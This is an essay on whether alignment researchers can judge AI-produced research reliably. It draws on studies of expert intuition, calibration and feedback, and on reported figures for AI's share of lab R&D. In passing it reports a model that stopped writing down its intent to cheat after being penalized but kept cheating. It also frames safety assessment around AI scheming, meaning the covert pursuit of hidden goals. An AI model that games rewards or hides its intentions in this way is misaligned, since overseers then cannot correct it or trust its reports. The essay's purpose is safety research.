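# Can alignment researchers keep calibrated judgment when AI does most of the research?

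## What alignment researchers judge and what AI now does for them

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Until recently, the people who judged the results of this research had mostly produced similar results themselves, by hand. AI systems now write much of the code, run many of the experiments and draft a growing share of the findings, so human researchers increasingly act as reviewers who decide whether the AI's work is sound. Developers rely on those decisions when judging whether a new system is safe to release.

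### Proofs, methods, experiments and arguments

Suppose a laboratory wants a model that does not lie to its users. One researcher might prove that, under stated assumptions, a certain training procedure rewards honest answers more than dishonest ones. Another might devise a combination of training data and rewards that lowers the rate of false statements, and report the score before and after. A third might run an experiment, such as training a small model to deceive (a "model organism") and checking whether a probe of its internal activity detects the lies. Someone must then argue what the experiment shows, for instance that a probe that caught lies in the small model would also catch them in a much larger one that nobody had trained to lie.

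A reviewer can check a proof line by line and a training method against its benchmark scores, but alignment research also depends on arguments about how an AI system would behave, which are harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, explains why. Developers cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests and simulated attacks, and infer from them how the system would behave where it could do serious harm. Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, because the benchmark usually measures something close to what researchers want and a bad idea shows up as a lower score.

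### AI's share of the work in late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a set of such figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The rating uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. The 26% is for August, up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous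 in none of it.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. So this measure of how far AI has taken over the research is partly an AI system's judgment, the kind a human reviewer would have to check.

OpenAI gives a broadly similar account in its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that works through a long task on its own, using tools. Running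 time is a poor measure of contribution because an agent can spend a day on something a person would have dropped after an hour. The intervention rate is more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". Agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems, which run finished models. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate on delegated tasks may not hold for research in general.

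People still do most of the choosing and judging. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but in *When AI builds itself* Anthropic says the remaining human advantage is in taste and judgment, including "which results to trust". Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the test does not show that they match the researchers,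 because the higher scores come only from moments at which the researcher had gone wrong.

METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of work with unusual access to the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

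That last limit matters most for alignment. These numbers describe AI research and development as a whole. Alignment research probably resembles the rest in writing code and running experiments, but we can learn much less from the numbers about the interpretation of results.

### From doing research to judging it

Bowkis and colleagues outline how the division of labor could shift. In an early stage, AI agents take on fairly open-ended jobs: they optimize models against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs. People set the targets and interpret the results, deciding whether they would hold outside the experiment and whether a model has improved or only learned to score well on the metric.

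Even at this stage, the agents make choices that a reviewer may never see. An agent given a seemingly well-defined job such as red teaming, the search for situations in which a model misbehaves, still has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. Each choice affects what the human researcher concludes about the whole experiment.

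In a later stage, the agents invent the research paradigms and metrics, propose the directions and increasingly assemble the case for safety themselves, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to human researchers. People evaluate the outputs, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare people in this role to a funding body that evaluates the results of a research grant. The comparison fits because a funder reads the report without having made the many small decisions behind it, and influences the work mainly by deciding whether to fund more of it.

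Late 2026 looks mostly like the early stage. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and in August high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that devise new alignment training methods, but they still work against benchmarks that people chose. A researcher can act as a funder on one project and a hands-on interpreter on another, though, and the volume of AI work pushes researchers toward the funder's role. When agents do three workdays of work for every human workday, a researcher who reads everything has time for little else. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives a sense of how small a share people review, though it checks for risky conduct and does not grade research. According to IT之家, the system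 flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human.

### The overall safety assessment

All this research feeds one judgment, which Bowkis and colleagues call the overall safety assessment. In general terms it is an estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. They define it more narrowly, in terms of scheming, by which they mean that a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If Agent N is the current system and Agent N+1 its successor, the assessment is the conditional probability

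P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

A risk assessment can be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), a risk report, a compilation of experiments or one person's opinion. A developer wants the estimate both to be accurate and to show low risk, but an accurate estimate may show high risk. An assessment that correctly puts the chance of scheming at 30% is a success, and the developer should then hold the system back. An assessment is dangerous when it wrongly shows low risk.

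An error in assessing one agent can also affect the assessment of the next, because Agent 0 helps produce the evidence about Agent 1, and Agent 1, once deployed, helps produce the evidence about Agent 2. The assessment of a system that will do alignment research must therefore also cover whether people will be able to judge that system's research well enough to assess its successor.

Actual assessments are much looser than the formula. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of model use. METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the granularity and framing of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. When a company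 uses its employees' impressions as evidence, its safety argument depends partly on how well calibrated those employees are.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the claims that a calibrated reviewer is 80% confident in are true. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound work from flawed work, regardless of how confident the reviewer is.

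If 80 of 100 papers are sound, a reviewer who gives each one an 80% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the 20 flawed ones. A second reviewer sorts the same papers into a pile of 80, of which 76 are sound, and a pile of 20, of which 4 are sound. This reviewer discriminates well, since 5% of the large pile is flawed and 80% of the small one is. But if the second reviewer gives papers in the large pile a 99% chance of being sound and those in the small pile a 70% chance, both figures are too high, the second by 50 percentage points. A laboratory that trusted the 70% figure would build on papers from the small pile, most of which are flawed. Changing the figures to 95% and 20% would fix the calibration and leave the sorting unchanged.

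The reviewer who always says 80% is calibrated only while 80% of the papers are sound. If the share of sound papers from AI systems changes to 60% or 95%, the same reviewer becomes miscalibrated and will not notice until somebody establishes which papers were flawed.

Reviewers need discrimination to keep bad results out of a safety assessment's evidence, and calibration to reach a number that a developer can act on. Calibration can only be measured over many judgments. An assessment of a single system turns out right or wrong only once, so evidence about a reviewer's calibration has to come from the smaller, more numerous judgments that the assessment is based on.

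The question is whether researchers who review AI-produced work can still tell good work from bad, and whether they know how well they can. Reviewers who have become worse at this can ask for a replication or a delay if they realize it, but otherwise they will approve the work.

### Can automated alignment research be safe?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says there is "a real shot" at doing so. He thinks it is worth trying because making very powerful AI safe may take an enormous amount of difficult work, human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI labor could speed up the development of more capable systems regardless. To succeed, researchers would have to find ways to evaluate automated work, especially work they can't check with experiments or formal methods. They would also have to prevent scheming or get good research in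 spite of it, and the laboratories would have to commit enough time, computing power and staff. He calls failure at any of these "unfortunately plausible". He is hopeful because researchers could first automate the work that they can check with experiments and proofs, then use a great deal of it to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He also thinks people could keep supervising the work, and intervene when they see a problem, even after AI systems match the best human experts.

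Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, even if no AI system intends harm. They think a body of alignment research could look compelling, survive extensive human checking and still be wrong, so that researchers would not know they had failed. They trace this risk to hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what an experiment implies about alignment and combining many results into a single probability. They also expect reviewers to find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here an over-optimistic assessment could lead to a misaligned system being used before anyone corrects the mistake. They argue that this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

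Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith less than the two titles suggest, since both treat evaluation as a central obstacle. They differ on how much the research that people can check helps with the research they can't. Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Bowkis and colleagues think empirical work already requires the hard judgment, when somebody decides what a result means for a system that nobody can safely test.

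## When expert intuition can be trusted

People's good record in ordinary science is grounds for optimism about AI-produced research only if whatever made their judgment good is still present. Psychologists have spent decades studying what makes expert judgment good, mostly in firefighters, nurses, clinicians, financial analysts and weather forecasters. Two schools long disagreed about how good that judgment is. Gary Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, observes experienced professionals at work and tends to rate their judgment highly. Daniel Kahneman helped found the "heuristics and biases" school, which compares professional judgments with statistical predictions and is usually more skeptical.

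Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to find exactly where they disagreed, and mostly failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what the expert is judging. The expert must also have had enough practice with those cues, with quick, clear feedback on whether their judgments were right.

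### Intuition as recognition

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list and compare their options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that the researchers had guessed they would compare. They recognized the fire as a familiar kind, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. They did it if it seemed to work, tried to fix it if it had a flaw, and moved on to another option only when they couldn't fix it.

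Chess masters can glance at a position from a real game and then reconstruct it far better than novices can. Larrick and Feiler (2015) explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Masters have learned many meaningful positions (one estimate is 50,000 to 100,000), and a familiar position suggests a good move.

Experts often can't explain what they have recognized. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify babies developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers discussed particular cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training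 program for new staff. So the fact that someone can't explain an intuition is a poor reason to dismiss it, at least if that person has seen many sick infants.

Kahneman and Klein define intuition as the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon did, as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The two conditions follow from this definition. A nurse can't recognize an infection that produces no early signs, and she can't learn which signs matter unless she repeatedly finds out which babies were ill.

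As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview, and felt strongly that he knew each one. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and later named this the illusion of validity.

### Valid cues, and why they do not mean certainty

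Validity is a property of the task and doesn't depend on the expert's skill. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably shows some sign of it, even if a particular commander hasn't learned to see it. By contrast, if public information reliably predicted how a stock would do, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price, so even a trader with thirty years' experience has few reliable signs to recognize.

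Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same group. They rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' forecasts of political and economic events for some fifteen years and found them no more accurate over the long term than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this consistent failure as a sign that the problem lies in the environment, and they call the task "simply impossible". This argument is weaker than the one about stocks, where there is an independent reason to expect no usable cues. They partly infer the lack of cues in politics from the experts' failure, which a lack of feedback could also have caused.

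A valid environment can still be full of uncertainty. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the visible cards and the way opponents bet are reliably related to the odds, so a player who reads them well makes better bets and comes out ahead over a long evening. Kahneman and Klein count poker, bridge and even warfare as valid in this sense. The uncertainty makes learning harder, because it takes many hands to tell bad play from bad cards.

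Where cues are weak, simple formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with those made by formula. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the people in 8, and in 65 there was no real difference. The formulas were often wrong too, but they did better largely because they used weak cues the same way every time, whereas a clinician who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions.

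### Confidence, and the edges of a skill

People can't tell where an intuition came from just by having it, and a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgment. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise against treating feeling confident as evidence of being accurate. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the available information is, and information can be consistent because it all repeats the same weak evidence.

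Feeling confident in an answer is weak evidence that it is right, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is five cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered ten cents, as did up to 90% at less selective universities. More generally, Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

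Some professionals seem to know where their competence ends. Klein noticed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse to give judgments outside their area. Their fields have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. The feedback that builds a skill may also teach people its limits, but Klein's observation covers only a few professions, and nobody tested this explanation for it.

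When professionals get good feedback on only some of their tasks, their confidence can carry over to related tasks where they have less skill. Auditors can be good at checking hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its stock is underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the norm among professionals. The analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term questions, but feedback on long-term ones is too late, sparse and ambiguous to correct the confidence carried over from the short-term ones. Outsiders can't easily see where a professional's skill stops either.

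Expertise therefore has to be assessed task by task. A researcher may be excellent at judging whether training code is correct but lack comparable skill at judging what an experiment implies about a much larger model.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist knows a lot about weather systems, has current data, and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. Hogarth's contrasting example is an emergency room physician, who often never learns whether a judgment was correct because the patient doesn't come back, goes to another doctor, or never gets a definite diagnosis.

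Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected many of them. Their illnesses appeared to confirm his predictions, so plenty of practice and prompt feedback made him surer of an ability he didn't have.

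Accurate feedback can also mislead people who apply its lessons in a different setting. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting where people learn from the one where they use what they learned. An environment is kind when the two match and wicked when they don't. A firefighter who has learned from hundreds of house fires is in a wicked environment when called to a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

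James Shanteau had already noticed that psychologists who found experts' judgment poor had mostly studied judgments of human behavior, as in clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that competence depends partly on the task, and compared the features of tasks that experts do well with those of tasks they do badly.

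| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays still | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
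| Objective analysis available | Only subjective analysis |
| The problem breaks into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians and insurance analysts were among the experts who performed well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups, another example of fractionated expertise.

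The table is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. Its features tend to occur together, so comparing occupations can't show which matter most. Some may also be results of expertise rather than causes, since skilled fields will probably develop objective methods and decision aids over time. Blacksmiths a thousand years ago were skilled but had few of either.

### The lens model

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, quantifies the two conditions. A judge looks at a series of cases, each with the same set of cues, and makes an estimate for each. In one study, three pathologists looked at 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe the disease was. The researcher compared the ratings with how many months each patient had survived.

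The analysis fits two linear regressions to the same cues. One predicts the truth (survival) and the other predicts the judge's estimates (severity ratings). The lens model equation combines the results:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a**, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the truth.
- **R_e**, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. This is environment validity expressed as a number.
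- **R_s**, consistency, is how closely the judge's estimates follow the judge's own linear rule. It falls if the judge treats similar cases differently.
- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something real that is missing from the list of cues, or combines the cues in some useful way that a linear rule can't capture.

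When C = 0, the second half of the equation drops out. A skilled judge with G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.8 then has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, in an environment with strong cues (R_e = 0.9). Where R_e = 0.4, the same judge's achievement falls to about 0.29, although the judge weighs the cues just as well and just as consistently. Even a perfect user of those cues, with G and R_s both at 1, could get no higher than 0.4.

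Knowledge outside the listed cues can improve judgment, especially where those cues are weak. If C is 0.2 instead of zero, the judge's achievement rises from 0.65 to 0.70 in the predictable environment and from 0.29 to 0.40 in the unpredictable one. An expert who seems to do better than the listed cues allow in an unpredictable field may be using information that the researchers did not record.

The equation covers only part of what a reviewer needs, because achievement is a correlation, and a correlation doesn't change if the judge adds twenty points to every estimate. Achievement is therefore much closer to discrimination than to calibration.

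### What the lens studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers from five decades, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. Average achievement was 0.55. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and environmental predictability 0.79, while C averaged only 0.05. The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and also describes average achievement as fairly high.

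Across all the environments, predictability had almost no correlation with either matching or consistency. People used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones but got worse results, as in the worked example. However, 208 of the environments were laboratory studies, most with only two or three cues. In the field studies, people were more consistent where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. The field result fits Kahneman and Klein better, since they expect weak cues to reduce the judge's skill as well as limit the results that skill can achieve.

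The findings on feedback are more awkward for them. Karelaia and Hogarth compared people's first and last judgments in 163 environments, with about 100 practice trials on average. Achievement rose by 0.18, but they found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgment helped. Information about the task did help, such as how strongly each cue was related to the truth.

When cues predict imperfectly, a single outcome depends on luck as well as the quality of the judgment, as in poker, so someone who changes their rule after every miss may only become less consistent. The result suggests that people learn slowly from outcomes in noisy tasks, and faster if someone also tells them which features separated the good cases from the bad. It doesn't show that people can't learn from outcomes, because a hundred trials is very little practice next to the thousands of hours that a chess master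 or a senior nurse has put in.

How people get the cues also seems to matter. In tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. These were different tasks in different studies, so the gap could have other causes, but an experiment on skin disease described by Larrick and Feiler is consistent with it. Residents, who were relative novices, diagnosed better if they read a complete list of the visible signs before looking at a photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way. Experts who work from somebody else's summary, as reviewers of an AI agent's report often do, may lose part of their skill.

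*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies that gave people feedback during the task, on the grounds that business managers and physicians seldom get any. Across the remaining 31 studies, average achievement (the correlation between judgments and actual outcomes) was 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems. Achievement varied widely between tasks. It was 0.96 for weather forecasters predicting temperature and a little over 0.7 when they predicted precipitation. Another group of meteorologists, who judged from radar scans whether there would be hail, scored 0.43. Professional security analysts predicting returns scored 0.12, and the correlation between three pathologists' severity ratings and patients' survival was zero.

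Experts did no better overall than students, scoring 0.37 against 0.40 before the corrections and 0.47 against 0.46 after them. This comparison is rough because the two groups mostly judged different things. The weather study allows a cleaner comparison because the same four people made all the forecasts. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters, and that a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts were.

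### The forecasting tournaments

Two years after Kahneman and Klein called long-range political forecasting impossible, Tetlock began a project which suggested that at least some political forecasting is possible. He and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions with definite answers, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. They could update their estimates as news came in, and the organizers scored the estimates once the answers were known.

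Some people consistently forecast political events well without special access to information, in a field where experts had a reputation for doing no better than chance. After each year, Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues put the top 2% or so into teams of "superforecasters". If those people had merely been lucky, they should have slipped back toward the average the following year, but they didn't. The researchers also randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course in probability and some to work in teams, and both groups became more accurate.

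The tournament results don't establish that Kahneman and Klein were wrong about the conditions, because most of the questions closed within months and their claim was about the long term. Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study had declined toward chance by about five years out. The tournaments do show that there are usable cues for predicting political events over a few months, and that experts' poor record was bad evidence to the contrary. Commentators and analysts usually make vague predictions that nobody scores, so they could have spent a career among valid cues without learning to use them.

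On this reading, the tournament supplied the missing feedback, and the case supports the two conditions. The reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The project also selected, trained and grouped its forecasters, so it is hard to tell how much scoring them contributed. Many of the best forecasters were already good in their first year, before they had received much feedback. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate effort. Superforecasters tend to work more like analysts. They look up how often similar events have happened, search for reasons to adjust that figure, and revise it in small steps. Their success may show that careful reasoning can do well where intuition would not.

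Experts' failure at a task doesn't prove that the task is hopeless until somebody has tried asking precise questions and keeping score, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to improve judgment in a difficult field. But a judgment can be scored only once the correct answer is known. When that answer comes decades later, or never, experts can be scored only on other, shorter-term questions, and fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt how far that track record carries over.

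## Which alignment tasks let researchers learn good judgment

Alignment researchers can get answers to some questions within an hour and may never get answers to others, so they can become good judges of one kind of work and remain poor judges of another. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise metric improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was a good one, how to interpret the result and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or formal method that can settle a question, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

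These categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a scale from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for recognizing one. The tasks that are hard to supervise are the fuzzy ones that people judge badly. Proofs and measured scores are roughly at the crisp end, conceptual arguments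 are at the fuzzy end, and ordinary experiments are in between.

### Formal proof

Proofs have the most reliable cues in alignment research. Each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, and a reader who doubts a step can try to derive it or look for a counterexample. A counterexample settles the matter at once, so nobody has to wait to see how a deployed model behaves. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because its evaluation methods are so strong, and he notes that people have historically done decently at judging whether a proof is correct, even without a computer to check it. A mathematician can therefore learn to sense that a step is wrong before being able to say why, and that sense deserves some trust.

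Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is about the right thing. Suppose someone proves that a training procedure makes honesty a model's best policy, provided that the people grading its answers make only random mistakes. A reviewer can verify every line, but real graders share blind spots, and the proof doesn't show how much that matters. Carlsmith counts turning ideas such as agency into formal definitions as conceptual research. A researcher who has checked a thousand proofs may have had no practice at judging whether the definitions fit a real AI system.

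### Improving a measured score

Much practical alignment work consists of improving a measurement, such as how often a model deceives its users. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported how well AI agents do this. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). For each failure, they picked a small open model with that problem and set five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to fix it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and got a score from a separate evaluator. The five shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours.

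The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raised the model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, the method had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. A method was also rejected if it significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

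A model can improve on the benchmarks it is trained to improve on without improving elsewhere, so the researchers hid one additional benchmark for each failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods nearly always beat the original model in automated audits, where another AI system improvises conversations to provoke the bad behavior.

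For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours developing methods of their own. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The agents revised their ideas repeatedly after seeing the scores, which the researchers could not do. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high because of luck. If 150 equally good methods had independent random errors, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a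 direct contest.

The researchers lacked the quick feedback that lets people learn this kind of work. With such feedback, a good first guess seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the two sets did about equally well.

A reviewer who follows hundreds of these attempts can learn which methods tend to raise a score and, from the hidden benchmarks, which gains carry over to new tests. For example, when the agents optimized only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize. But the reviewer can't learn from a score whether the benchmarks measure what matters, and even a simple pass mark can mislead. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed the capability check, because it had too few test questions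 to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, all scored on the audit the agent was optimizing for, so some of it may again be luck. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the agents could not work on failures that have no benchmark yet.

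### Ordinary experiments

One of Carlsmith's examples of normal science in alignment is an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model stopped writing it down but kept cheating. A reviewer can judge such a finding by the size of the effect, the control conditions and whether other models do the same. Further experiments provide feedback, and Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run them. They can study a model's internals as well as its behavior and repeat experiments at computer speed, while a biologist has to wait for slower physical processes.

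In one test, experts did poorly at predicting which research ideas work, even though these look like good conditions for learning. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They asked 25 experts which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The experts worked in panels of five on five topics, one of them alignment, and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. By majority vote, they got 48.9% of 45 pairs right, about the rate expected by chance.

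With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The result rules out a highly reliable panel but not a modestly useful one. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset.

Two of the other figures probably aren't signs of skill. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. Accuracy rises to 60% if only the best expert on each topic is counted, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their results on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five coin-tossers would usually get nearly 70% right.

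The experts shared a bias toward mathematical complexity, which often misled them when the more complex idea was the worse one. In lens model terms, they gave a visible cue too much weight.

Better cues were available, because a language model learned to use them. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and their outcomes, which raised its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs from about 52% to 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs it scored 64.4%, only seven more correct answers than the experts, which is weak evidence that it predicts better than they do. The larger test shows that a description of two ideas contains useful information about which one will work. A researcher may see too few outcomes to learn the pattern, and rarely makes a definite prediction beforehand. Some of the pattern may also be peculiar to published papers. The system got 63.6% right on 33 comparisons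 involving unpublished ideas, but that is too small a sample to settle the question.

Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) analyzed 269 proposed changes to programs for eight small machine learning tasks. They ran each change and asked five models to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction of the score change right 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half the variance in the outcomes (R² = 0.49, a correlation of 0.70). But R² was 0.94 for a task on detecting toxic comments and only 0.39 for one on identifying dog breeds. Good judgment on one of these tasks would therefore be a poor guide to good judgment on the other, though an outsider would probably call both routine machine learning. Bansal and colleagues ran each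 change only once, so some of the unexplained variance may be unpredictable noise.

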